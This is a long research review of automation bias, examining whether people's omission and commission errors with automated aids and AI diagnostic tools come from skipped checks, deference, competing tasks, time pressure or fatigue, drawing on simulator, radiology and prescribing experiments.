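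Every student was shown both sources, so nobody could make an error by skipping a check. The text also explained what the gauges meant, so students could hardly look at them without taking in the information. The studies are therefore a fairly clean test of how people weigh the two sources, though only in imaginary decisions where each source's reliability is known.

Students generally chose the more reliable source. On a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), their average was 0.01. But individual averages clustered around −0.33 and +0.33, which Skitka took as a sign of systematic differences between people. Students would get exactly those scores if they followed the better source in the 12 choices that had one and always broke ties the same way in the other six. Always favoring the computer in ties would give 6/18, or 0.33, and always favoring the gauges would give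 −0.33. If that is what students did, their preferences affected only choices where neither source was better.

Two further studies, one about a car (69 students) and one about a nuclear power plant (61 students), also found no preference for the computer on average, but students tended to prefer whichever source called for action. When the plant's computer recommended an emergency shutdown and the gauges looked normal, the average score was 0.36, meaning students sided with the computer in about 68% of choices. When the gauges showed overheating and the computer reported no problem, the average score was −0.38, and students sided with the computer in about 31% of choices.

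This preference for action would make people more likely to obey a false warning, which is a commission error, but less likely to ignore a bad gauge reading while the aid is silent, which is an omission error. So in these scenarios, what people did with evidence they had already seen did not make both errors more likely. In AutoCAMS, both the right and the wrong diagnosis called for a repair, so a preference for action cannot explain why students chose the wrong one.

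These results do not show that commission errors come from skipped checks, as Skitka concluded, because people might also look at a real gauge without taking in its reading. The gauges in the scenarios could give wrong readings, so the studies did not test whether students would follow a conclusive one.

### Evidence that is already in view

Some contrary evidence reaches people without a deliberate check. Ice can change how an airplane handles, and the pilot may feel the change through the controls. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, had 27 pilots fly 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a display that showed the icing, and nine had a display that showed them what to do.

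Accurate information helped, but with inaccurate information the pilots did worse than those without an aid. The unaided pilots had to rely on the airplane's behavior and the ordinary instruments, so the aided pilots probably had useful evidence that they did not act on. The drop in performance does not show whether they missed this evidence or noticed it and overruled it, because a busy pilot can miss a vibration as easily as a gauge. Wrong information hurt performance especially when the pilots were unfamiliar with the type of icing. A pilot who does not know how a type of icing feels has weaker evidence against the aid, and so has more reason to follow it.

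Mammograms present a similar problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes the best-known experiment in detail. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which expresses how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

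| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The mammogram was in view throughout, but it contains many places to look, so a radiologist may not have examined the relevant one. Sánchez reports the radiologists' ratings but no gaze measurements for this experiment. The results show that wrong suggestions can strongly influence even experienced readers, but without gaze data they cannot show whether the readers searched too little, misread what they saw, or trusted the suggestion over their own reading.

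The difference between experience groups does not settle this either. Experienced radiologists may search more thoroughly, but they may also get stronger evidence from the same look. After ten correct suggestions out of ten, Laplace's rule puts the odds that the next one is correct at 11 to 1. By Bayes' rule, a reader should then defer to the aid if their own impression favors a different answer by 4 to 1, but not if it does so by 30 to 1. Some of the early deference may therefore have been reasonable, although the suggestions later proved much less reliable.

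The table also has no column for radiologists working alone, so part of each drop may reflect the help they got from correct suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) makes a more useful comparison because its nine readers judged 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

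Withdrawn attention does not explain this result well, because a mark draws the reader's eye to the feature. Some inexperienced readers may have passed over a normal vessel that looks like an aneurysm when reading without AI, but examined and misjudged it when the AI marked it. If so, they made the commission error because they paid more attention to the vessel and lacked the experience to interpret it.

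Readers' reasons for changing their minds offer some direct evidence of how they weigh an aid's advice against their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they revised their ratings after seeing AI output. Their reasons were split roughly evenly among having overlooked a finding, trusting the AI more than their first judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. People are not always good at explaining their own decisions, and some of these revisions were good ones. Still, the residents' answers suggest that an aid can either redirect a reader's attention or replace the reader's judgment, depending on the case.

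If people follow wrong advice because of how they weigh advice in general, it should matter little whether the advice comes from a machine or a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much when it was attributed to an AI system as when it was attributed to a human expert. This makes it less likely that physicians defer to machines in particular, though they may also check less when they trust a human expert.

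### Separating sensitivity from a shifted criterion

Signal detection theory can separate poor uptake of evidence from a tendency to accept advice. In this theory, each look at the data produces an impression somewhere on a scale from "clearly nitrogen" to "clearly oxygen." Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that the two faults produce, measured in standard deviations. The criterion is the point on the scale where the operator switches from one answer to the other.

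An operator who pays less attention to the readings should have a lower d′. An operator who defers to the aid moves the criterion, so that only a strong impression of an oxygen fault leads them to reject a nitrogen diagnosis. Researchers can estimate sensitivity from how often people accept right and wrong advice:

d′ = z(share of right advice accepted) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The table shows four operators with an aid that is right 95% of the time. Giving the aid its proper weight under Bayes' rule moves the criterion by ln(19)/d′.

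| Operator | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the data well and ignores the aid | 93.3% | 6.7% | 3 |
| Reads the data well and gives the aid its proper weight | 99.3% | 30.2% | 3 |
| Reads the data poorly and ignores the aid | 69.1% | 30.9% | 1 |
| Reads the data poorly and gives the aid its proper weight | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 1 |

The good reader who uses the aid and the poor reader who ignores it accept about the same share of wrong advice. Only their responses to right advice distinguish them, so an experiment that counts only commission errors cannot tell them apart. Using the aid raises the good reader's overall accuracy from 93.3% to 97.9%, even though commission errors become more than four times as common.

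Because the method uses totals, it can make skipped checks look partly like deference. Suppose an operator accepts the advice without looking in 30% of cases, and in the rest reads the data well and ignores the aid. This operator accepts about 95% of right advice and 35% of wrong advice. The formula gives a d′ of 2.1 and a criterion shifted toward the aid, although the operator never weighed the aid against the data. A click log would reveal the skipped checks.

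Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied signal detection theory to ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Berger and colleagues conclude that people distinguish right from wrong advice poorly and rely on advice too little.

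When people in these data disagreed with the AI, they gave too little weight to good advice more often than they gave too much to bad advice. People may still discount raw data in other settings. The AI here was right in 77% of cases overall, and an operator who has seen an aid succeed for weeks may treat its advice differently.

Berger and colleagues also calculated what a second person would have decided without seeing the AI's answer. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the second person would have given the same wrong answer as the AI in 53% of cases. Hard cases evidently mislead people and AI in similar ways. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a breast-imaging simulation with residents, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. Under that rule, a resident who would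 have made the same mistake without the AI still counts as biased.

People can also follow advice partially. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians moved about as far toward the exact plans an AI mentioned when its advice was poor as when it was good. But they chose treatments adjacent to its recommendation less often when the advice was good and somewhat more often when it was poor. Scoring each decision as "accepted" or "rejected" would miss much of this, including cases where a clinician noticed a problem with the advice and moved only partly away from it.

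### What decision times can add

Evidence-accumulation models use both the outcome of a decision and the time it takes. *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2026) explains a version in which each possible answer has its own running total of evidence. The person gives the answer whose total reaches its threshold first. How fast each total grows depends on the quality of the evidence and the attention the person gives it. A bias toward an answer appears as a lower threshold for that answer or, in some models, as a head start for its total.

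Suppose the operator chooses a diagnosis once the evidence for it reaches 100 units. The readings add 10 units per second for an oxygen fault and 4 for a nitrogen fault, so the operator correctly chooses oxygen after 10 seconds. If the aid's wrong diagnosis gives nitrogen a head start of 70 units, nitrogen reaches 100 first, after 7.5 seconds. Without a head start, an operator who reads the data badly might add 5 units per second for oxygen and 6 for nitrogen, and so choose nitrogen after about 17 seconds. The error is the same in both cases, but it happens much faster with a head start. Real models add random variation and fit the whole distribution of decision times.

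Inattention and discounting can both lower the rate at which evidence accumulates, so a low rate could reflect either one, even without a head start. An operator who reads the oxygen flow correctly but treats it as half as informative as it is will accumulate evidence from it more slowly. Advice can also affect the rate if the person treats it as evidence throughout the decision and not just as a starting assumption.

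*A race to belief* (2025) illustrates the second possibility. People chose whether to consult an AI or a human in different situations, and their preferences appeared in the rate of accumulation, while the starting point was nearly neutral. The study did not include conflicts between advice and raw data, but it shows that a preference for a source need not shift the starting point. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) proposes that easily available AI answers mainly shift the starting point, and that making people examine the answer would return the starting point to neutral. This is still a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by fitting an accumulation model to decisions made with wrong advice.

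A model of this kind has already separated caution from evidence uptake in a medical task. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people, who had no medical role in the task, to agree or disagree with advice about whether X-rays showed a fracture. The advice supposedly came from an AI or from other participants, and was right about 65% of the time. People agreed with 82% of the right advice and 26% of the wrong advice. The supposed source made no clear difference to how often they agreed, but they took 90 milliseconds longer to respond when it was the AI.

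In the model, the delay came from higher thresholds, meaning people wanted more evidence before deciding about the AI's advice. The rate at which they gathered evidence did not differ between advisors. This counts against the idea that an AI label by itself makes people take in less of the image, at least when the advice is often wrong.

The thresholds are hard to interpret, however, because in the best-fitting model they also depended on whether the advice was correct. A threshold is the amount of evidence a person requires to make a decision, and it is usually assumed to be set before they examine the case, when they cannot yet know whether the advice is right. The threshold estimates may therefore include some of the effect of the image itself.

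Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, measured whether advice makes decisions more efficient. Students judged whether a shape was closer to a circle or an ellipse, with an aid that was right 82% of the time, an aid that was right 50% of the time, or no aid. The measure was a capacity coefficient:

C(t) = ln F(unaided, t) / ln F(aided, t)

F is the share of responses people have made by time t. If they have made 50% of unaided responses and 60% of aided ones by 600 milliseconds, C is 0.693/0.511, or about 1.36. People decide more efficiently with the aid when C is above 1 and less efficiently when it is below 1.

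In the first experiment, correct advice left overall efficiency about the same as without an aid, while wrong advice reduced it on easy shapes. Wrong advice lowered accuracy when it came from the reliable aid but had no clear effect when it came from the unreliable one. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as complacency, in which people neglect the shape because they rely on the aid.

The response times suggest that students did not ignore the shapes entirely. With the reliable aid, they took 77 milliseconds longer on difficult shapes when the advice was wrong than when it was right. They could not have slowed down for wrong advice without processing the shape to some extent. But if those times come mainly from correct responses, they are weak evidence about the trials on which students followed the wrong advice. Zhang and colleagues also cite work by Kneeland, Houpt and Juvina (2024) in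 which people seemed to switch between the aid and the raw information from trial to trial. Such switching would produce the misleading mixture of skipped checks and apparent deference described above.

Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students because they were right less than half the time when the reliable aid gave wrong advice on difficult shapes. The researchers took this as a sign that the students were not engaged in the task. But strong automation bias would also produce such low accuracy, so the exclusion may have removed the students whose decisions would have been most informative.

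In a second experiment, aids of different reliability appeared in random order within each session. Whether a piece of advice was right mattered more than which aid gave it. People may need uninterrupted experience with one aid before its reliability affects how they use it.

An experimenter could separate discounting from inattention by fitting an accumulation model, recording gaze, and asking people what the readings showed. Deference would be the better explanation if people had looked at a contrary reading, could report it, and had a starting point in the model strongly biased toward the aid's answer. Inattention would be the better explanation if they could not report the reading and accumulated evidence slowly. Getting enough errors to fit the model would be difficult. Zhang and colleagues' reliable aid gave wrong advice on about 36 of the 200 difficult trials each student completed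 with it. With an aid that is right 99% of the time, collecting 36 wrong answers would take 3,600 trials, and a person who sees that many failures may no longer trust the aid in the same way.

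## Whether competing tasks drive both errors

The operator who missed the oxygen leak was busy with a log. If both errors happen because attention moves to other work, an operator with no other work should rarely make either. Experiments support this prediction when checking takes only a glance. When checking is harder, people miss unreported problems and follow wrong advice even with nothing else to do.

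Withdrawn attention can mean two things here, and they lead to different predictions. In reallocation, the operator stops checking the tank to work on the log, and the log benefits. In saved effort, the operator stops checking and no other task benefits. Parasuraman and Manzey's model allows both, since it lets task load turn a tendency into inattention and also describes people learning to be careless.

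| Observation | Reallocation | Saved effort |
|---|---|---|
| The experimenter removes the rival task | Checking recovers | Checking stays reduced |
| A person skips checks while a rival task is present | The rival task goes better | The rival task goes no better |
| The person's total effort | About the same | Lower |

### Monitoring with and without other tasks

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the multitask version, they tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people the routine's reliability stayed constant, at a low or a high level,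 and for others it switched between the two every 10 minutes.

People whose automation had constant reliability detected 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose automation had variable reliability. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring was the only task, people detected nearly all failures, and whether reliability varied made no difference.

The group that detected 82% had the same tracking and fuel tasks as the group that detected 33%, so the lower rate was not simply the result of having three tasks to handle. The natural explanation is that people shifted attention from monitoring to the manual tasks. Those tasks kept requiring responses, which in SEEV's terms gave people a reason to expect new events there, while they could put off monitoring.

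The single-task result may also count against the saved-effort explanation, but only weakly. People who wanted to avoid work could have stopped monitoring then too, but monitoring a single task takes very little effort, so the result may show only that people don't skip checks that easy.

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the test more like real work by having the automation fail only once. People who also had manual tasks were more likely to miss this failure than people who only monitored. Earlier, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had people monitor simulated air traffic with an automated aid and no other task. Consistent with the 1996 result, they found no reliable evidence of complacency when the aid failed. This is weaker support because an experiment with few failures can easily miss a modest effect.

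### Wrong advice with no rival task

Results like these led many human factors researchers to think that automation bias also occurs only when people have several tasks. Lyell and Coiera (2017) checked this against studies published from 1983 to 2015 in *Automation bias and verification complexity*. Of 890 papers, 40 met their criteria, six of them in health care. They included only studies in which participants could check the automation and could do the task without it, which excludes people who followed an aid because they had no alternative.

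They rated each task for verification complexity, or how hard it is to check whether the automation is right. Verification complexity is low for a tank gauge with a marked danger zone and high for a diagnosis that takes four readings, two of which have to be compared.

Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in single tasks, and they suggest that total cognitive load matters, whether it comes from one hard task or several easier ones. Their review can't establish this. The single tasks that produced bias typically involved diagnosis and were also hard to verify, so either feature could be responsible. In addition, few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition.

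An experiment by Bailey and Scerbo (2007), described in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, suggests that complexity matters in monitoring as well. People monitored worse when they watched raw numbers and had to remember the critical values for four types of parameter than when they watched gauges with marked critical regions. Competing tasks are therefore not the only reason people miss failures.

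The breast screening readers in Taib and colleagues' study also had a single task, and they missed far more cancers when the AI had missed them too. Searching a mammogram is hard, so this fits Lyell and Coiera's account. It also means that omission and commission errors can't be neatly separated by whether they require competing tasks.

### Prescribing under different loads

The experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* varied the load directly. 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed medicines for nine imaginary patients. Each patient's list contained one medicine that was dangerous for them. Students could look up every medicine in a built-in drug reference, and the experimenters told them to use it to double-check the software's alerts.

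In three scenarios the alerts were correct, and in three they were switched off. In the other three, the software gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The experimenters also varied the work. Some scenarios listed three medicines and others listed eight. The rest listed three and interrupted the student, who had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose.

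| Error | Three medicines | Three medicines and an interruption | Eight medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, no alerts | 45.8% | 54.8% | 48.3% |
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine, wrong alerts | 79.2% | 79.3% | 75.0% |
| Left out the safe medicine, no alerts | 3.3% | 6.0% | 12.5% |
| Left out the safe medicine, wrong alerts | 69.2% | 59.5% | 64.2% |

Wrong alerts greatly increased both errors at every level of load. But when the alerts were wrong, neither the interruption nor the longer list significantly changed either error. The study was sized to detect differences of at least 25 percentage points between wrong alerts and no alerts, so it could have missed a smaller effect of load. Still, three of the four changes in the wrong-alert rows are decreases, and the fourth is an increase of only 0.1 points.

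The interruption did not simulate a competing task well, because students dealt with it and then went back to prescribing, with their partly completed orders still on the screen. In the 1993 experiment, by contrast, the tracking task went on the whole time.

The longer list may also have been too small a change. Students missed nearly half of the dangerous medicines without alerts whether the list was short or long, which the researchers took as a sign that the two versions were about equally difficult. However, the students found the longer scenarios significantly more demanding. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2014) also found that harder cases did not increase commission errors among general practitioners, although difficulty did affect their accuracy without advice.

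The log of the drug reference is more informative about attention. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) analyzed it for the scenarios without an interruption, where students had no time limit or competing demands. In scenarios where students used the reference, they spent 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts and 26.6% when the alerts were wrong. Fewer students opened the page on the dangerous medicine when the software was on but gave no alert for it.

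Checking therefore fell even though no other task competed for attention, which supports the saved-effort explanation. However, some students may have looked up the safe medicine flagged by the false alert instead of the dangerous medicine, which would be reallocation of attention within a single task. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two errors, because every scenario with a missing alert also had a false one. But students spent a smaller share of their time on the reference as a whole, so a switch from one page to another is unlikely to be the full explanation.

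Students may also have saved effort on the longer list. The median scenario took 2 minutes 45 seconds with three medicines and 5 minutes 25 seconds with eight, and students spent 33.6% and 19.5% of that time on the reference. They therefore read it for roughly 55 seconds with three medicines and 63 seconds with eight, which is about 18 seconds per medicine in the first case and 8 in the second. These figures are approximate because they combine an average share with a median time. Nobody was hurrying the students, so they could have read for longer.

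When the alerts were wrong, students who did not open the relevant page made more errors of both kinds, which is some of the better evidence that skipped checks contribute to both. However, 46% of students with wrong alerts made an omission error despite opening the page that would have revealed the danger, as did 35% of students with no alerts. Failing to use information one has just looked up is evidently common even without automation to rely on.

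A separate analysis of the experiment looked at how much cognitive load the students experienced. If overload caused the errors, students who made them should have experienced more load than the others. Those who made omission errors experienced less. They may have put in less effort and made errors as a result, or the work may have felt easy because they had skipped part of it. Both explanations point to saved effort more than to a lack of capacity. Students who made commission errors did not differ from the rest in cognitive load, which fits poorly with the view that both errors come from the same reduction in effort.

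### Where the saved attention goes

If people skip checks to do another task, they should do better at that task. In a 2001 study of aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, the attention that crews saved on checking did not appear to improve their performance on other tasks. This suggests that people skip checks to save effort, but the evidence is weak because pilots may already do routine tasks too well for a few more seconds of attention to help.

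Reallocation and saved effort may also be two parts of one cost. Suppose a person checks an aid only when

p × L > t × (e + r)

Here p is the chance that the aid is wrong, L is the loss that a check would prevent, and t is how many seconds the check takes. Each second of checking takes effort (e) and gives up what the person could have achieved on a rival task in that time (r). With no rival task, r is zero, but checking still takes effort.

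For example, if the aid is wrong 2% of the time and an uncaught error subtracts 100 points, a check saves 2 points on average. Checking subtracts 1 point for each second of effort, plus another 3 for each second taken from a rival task.

| Check | Cost with no rival task | Cost with a rival task |
|---|---|---|
| Glancing at a gauge (1 second) | 1 point, so worth making | 4 points, so not worth making |
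| Looking up a medicine (20 seconds) | 20 points, so not worth making | 80 points, so not worth making |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern resembles the experimental results. People monitor well when a glance is enough and they have nothing else to do, and they do worse when they also have a manual task. They skip difficult checks with or without a second task, so adding one changes little. Under the rule, people should also check more when more is at stake. The students' mistakes in the prescribing experiment harmed nobody, so doctors might look up more medicines for real patients than the students did.

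On this account, people skip checks before both kinds of error because they weigh the effort of checking in the same way. The account explains less well why some people open the right page and still err, since they have already made part of the effort. To explain their errors, one would have to assume that working out what the page implies is a large part of the effort.

### Time pressure

A deadline makes checking an automated aid harder, even without a second task. Rice and Keller (2009) found that people relied more on an aid when they had less time to decide. In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, pilots did worse with wrong information about icing than with no aid. Pilots in every group were short of time, so the experiment can't show how much time pressure contributed.

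Even a clear effect of time pressure would be hard to interpret. A person who can look at a gauge for only half a second gets weaker evidence from it and, by Bayes' rule, should give the aid more weight. That person may accept more wrong advice without making less effort or moving attention elsewhere.

An experimenter could learn more by measuring how much of the available time people leave unused. If they have ten seconds and accept the aid's diagnosis after three, without opening the readings, the deadline did not prevent them from checking. The deadline probably is the obstacle if they use all ten seconds and still can't finish the check.

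### Sleep loss

Tired people have less capacity, so they might save effort by trusting the aid. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested this in 2011 with 32 engineering students, who each used AutoCAMS in a day session and a night session a week apart. The night session ran between 4 and 8 a.m., after the students had been awake for more than 20 hours, and half of them did it first. Half had an aid that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also carried out the repair.

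The students checked more carefully when they were tired. They opened 97% of the necessary readings at night and 92% during the day, and they took 22.7 seconds at night before sending a repair order, compared with 19.6 during the day. The aid gave its only wrong diagnosis near the end of the second session, which was during the day for half the students and at night for the others. Seven of the 16 students who received it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night. The difference was statistically significant, but one more error at night would have made it nonsignificant on Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups.

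In the 2010 model, fatigue can affect attention, but here the effect was the opposite of what one would expect. Reichenbach and colleagues think the students knew they were impaired and compensated by taking more care, or perhaps kept busy to stay awake.

While checking more carefully at night, the students also rated their effort higher and became slower at their side task of clicking an icon. This looks like reallocation in reverse, with attention moving from a minor task to the checks. Sleepiness may explain some of the slowing, since their reactions were also about 5% slower on a simple test before the session. Saved effort describes the night sessions poorly, because the students worked harder.

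It better describes some students during the day. Of the 16 who met the failure then, seven followed the wrong diagnosis. They had opened an average of 75.5% of the necessary readings, and their checking declined over the session. When the aid failed, they opened 61.5%. The nine who rejected the diagnosis averaged 94.9%, and all of them checked the wrong diagnosis completely.

This is stronger evidence than the other AutoCAMS experiments provide that skipped checks precede commission errors, though it comes from only seven errors. The other tasks stayed the same throughout the three blocks with the aid, so a growing workload can't explain why these seven students checked less and less. They could still have given more attention to the icon and the carbon dioxide log. If so, their performance on those tasks should have improved as their checks became less complete, but Reichenbach and colleagues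 did not compare it with that of the nine students who rejected the diagnosis.

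## When missed events and wrongly accepted advice come apart

Most of the AutoCAMS experiments tested only whether people accept wrong advice, because the aid gave a wrong diagnosis but never missed a fault. They can't show whether people who skip checks on a diagnosis also overlook a leak the aid doesn't report. A few other experiments included both kinds of failure, and in several of them a change in training affected one error and left the other about the same. These results are evidence against a single level of attention that governs both errors, but the same kind of lapse could still occur separately in monitoring for faults and in checking the aid's advice.

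### What a dissociation can show

Psychologists call it a dissociation when something changes one kind of performance and not another. Suppose an experiment gave these (invented) error rates:

| Training | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 75% |
| Practice with missed alarms | 20% | 75% |
| Practice with wrong diagnoses | 80% | 30% |

If the missed-alarm training had been the only training that worked, one level of attention could still explain both errors. The training might have raised attention enough for people to notice a leak, but not enough to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

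A single level of attention can't explain the results for both kinds of training. People who practiced with missed alarms made fewer omission errors than people who practiced with wrong diagnoses, which would suggest they were more attentive, but they also made more commission errors, which would suggest they were less attentive.

But people can direct attention to one place and not another. After a burglar comes in through a window, a homeowner may start checking the windows every night and still forget the back door. Forgetting the windows and forgetting the door are the same kind of lapse, even though the burglary corrected only one of them. A crossed pattern like the one in the table therefore shows that the two errors have separate influences, but not whether the same step fails in each.

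Experiments also have to show that the rate of one error stayed the same, which is harder than showing that the other changed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, and the rate of an error that few people make can't fall much.

### Training with one kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues trained 24 engineering students in AutoCAMS and analyzed the results of 23, leaving out one who ignored the procedure for detecting faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. Training included ten faults. For about half the students, the aid gave no alert for two of the faults, and the experimenter's feedback made sure they knew it. For the others, the aid caught all ten.

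The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled most correctly, but it missed the 10th and 13th and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th. To measure monitoring, Bahner and colleagues counted how many readings students opened in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid was reporting no problem. An omission error meant not responding to a fault the aid had missed before a reading left its target range.

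| | Trained with missed alarms | Warned only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission errors at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission errors at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

Commission errors were common in both groups. Overall, 74% of students followed the wrong diagnosis, and the two groups hardly differed.

The groups were very small. The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to two of 11 trained students and eight of ten untrained ones. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, but the lack of an effect on commission errors is much weaker evidence that training doesn't affect them. If nine of 12 untrained students followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would be significant on Fisher's exact test only if three or fewer of the 11 trained students did.

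The order of the failures also matters. By the time the wrong diagnosis came, every student had experienced two missed alarms, and the untrained students had already caught up with the trained ones in noticing them. The two groups might therefore have made equal numbers of commission errors even if experiencing a missed alarm makes people more careful in general.

The first nine faults allow a fairer comparison, because the aid had not yet failed for the untrained students. On those faults, students opened about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the diagnoses, with no significant difference between the groups. Students also don't seem to have learned much about the aid's diagnoses from the missed alarms, since 17 of the 23 accepted a wrong one soon after the same aid had missed two faults.

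Among individual students, too, those who followed the wrong diagnosis (the commission error) had not made more omission errors than the others or monitored less while the aid was silent. Bahner and colleagues conclude that the errors are independent, which is too strong a conclusion from an experiment that gave each student two chances to make an omission error and one to make a commission error. Even if the errors had been exactly uncorrelated in these 23 people, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4.

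Skipped checks predicted commission errors. On the first nine faults, students who later followed the wrong diagnosis had opened 49% of the necessary readings, while those who rejected it had opened 89%. About 80% of the students who erred also cut short their check of the wrong diagnosis, compared with 45% in the two AutoCAMS experiments that had 29 commission errors between them. Students in those two experiments opened more than 90% of the necessary readings. Skipped checks seem to account for more errors when people check less in general.

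Monitoring did not predict omission errors in the same way. Students who caught the first missed alarm had not opened significantly more readings during silent periods than students who overlooked it. This is a difficulty for an attentional account, because inattention should explain omission errors more easily than wrongly accepted advice. The measure may partly explain the result, because it counts every reading a student opened, including those that could not have revealed the fault.

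Manzey, Bahner and Hüper had found the reverse pattern in 2006. People who practiced with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not open more readings while the aid was silent. The two experiments suggest a crossed pattern in what people look at, in which each kind of failure makes them more careful about the function that failed. The evidence for a crossed pattern in errors is incomplete because the 2006 experiment covered commission errors but not omission errors. Its result for silent periods was another null result and came from an exploratory analysis.

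Other research suggests that distrust of one function can spread to others, as it did in a 1996 study by Muir and Moray that Bahner and colleagues contrast with their own results. Foroughi and colleagues' participants also seemed to trust their three displays as a whole. In AutoCAMS, the experimenter's feedback showed which function had failed, which may have helped students judge the two functions separately.

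### Wrong advice and missing advice

Wickens and colleagues compared the two failures in a simulated process control task. People used an aid that was perfect for several trials and then, without warning, gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice. A control group worked without an aid throughout. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had mixed up the type of failure with how much people expected it, and this design made both failures a surprise.

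While the aid worked, people diagnosed problems faster and more accurately and had a lower workload. When it failed, wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People who stopped receiving advice took longer and were somewhat less accurate.

Equally unexpected failures can differ in how noticeable they are. People who are used to getting a recommendation will notice when it is missing and know they have to make the diagnosis themselves. But wrong advice looks just like right advice, and a missed alarm looks normal because a working alarm is silent most of the time. Missing advice is therefore a poor substitute for an alarm that fails to sound. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, where nothing on the screen revealed the fault the automation missed, 80% of the untrained students overlooked it, about the same share as followed the wrong diagnosis.

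The same lapse of attention could produce the whole difference in accuracy between wrong and missing advice. Suppose people check half of the aid's diagnoses, and are right 90% of the time when they examine the raw data. If the aid gives wrong advice, they will accept it whenever they don't check, so 45% of their diagnoses will be right. If the aid gives no advice, they have to examine the raw data every time, and 90% will be right. People are equally inattentive before both kinds of failure, but missing advice forces them to start paying attention.

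The greater harm from wrong advice is therefore not evidence of a second mechanism. It does matter for the design of aids, and Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid show when its advice is less certain. To compare the errors more fairly, an experimenter could have the aid display its usual "no fault" message when it misses a problem. The experimenter could also expose each person to both failures. Each person in this experiment experienced only one, so the results can't show whether the same people were vulnerable to both.

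### Both errors in the same flights

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, exposed each person to both kinds of failure. This is the flight study from Skitka's NASA report. Of the 39 students with the aid, only one made no commission errors, and nine followed all six wrong instructions.

The students' beliefs about the aid correlated with both errors, but the errors may not have correlated with each other. The feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility had a correlation of 0.44 with one error and 0.66 with the other, so the correlation between the errors could be anything from −0.38 to 0.97.

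Two other correlations bear on whether people trust each function separately. Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions made fewer commission errors (−0.44), as one would expect, but also fewer omission errors (−0.35). Doubts about the aid's instructions seem to have gone along with closer monitoring for events it failed to report. But the students gave these estimates after the flights, so those who monitored well may have noticed more of both kinds of failure.

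Skitka describes a second experiment, in which an intervention reduced only one type of error. In it, 144 students flew four simulated flights, with 48 students flying alone and the rest in pairs. One group learned that they could verify the aid's instructions, and another that they had to. A third group learned about omission and commission errors and how to prevent them by monitoring the instruments without being prompted and verifying every instruction. Half the crews saw the word "Verify" with each instruction.

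Learning about the errors reduced commission errors to an average of 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 among students who learned only that they could verify. It had no significant effect on omission errors, which averaged 1.85 across the experiment. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" significantly reduced either type of error.

Bahner and colleagues found the opposite, that training reduced omission errors but not commission errors. The experiments used different tasks and very different kinds of training, so the two results can't easily be combined into a crossed dissociation. About half of Skitka's crews also made no omission errors, which left less room for training to reduce them.

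A single attentional mechanism could also produce Skitka's result. An instruction from the aid can prompt people to remember their training, but when the aid is silent, they have to remember it without a prompt. A prompt to check was evidently not enough by itself, since the word "Verify" did not help. People may need both a reminder and an understanding of why the check matters.

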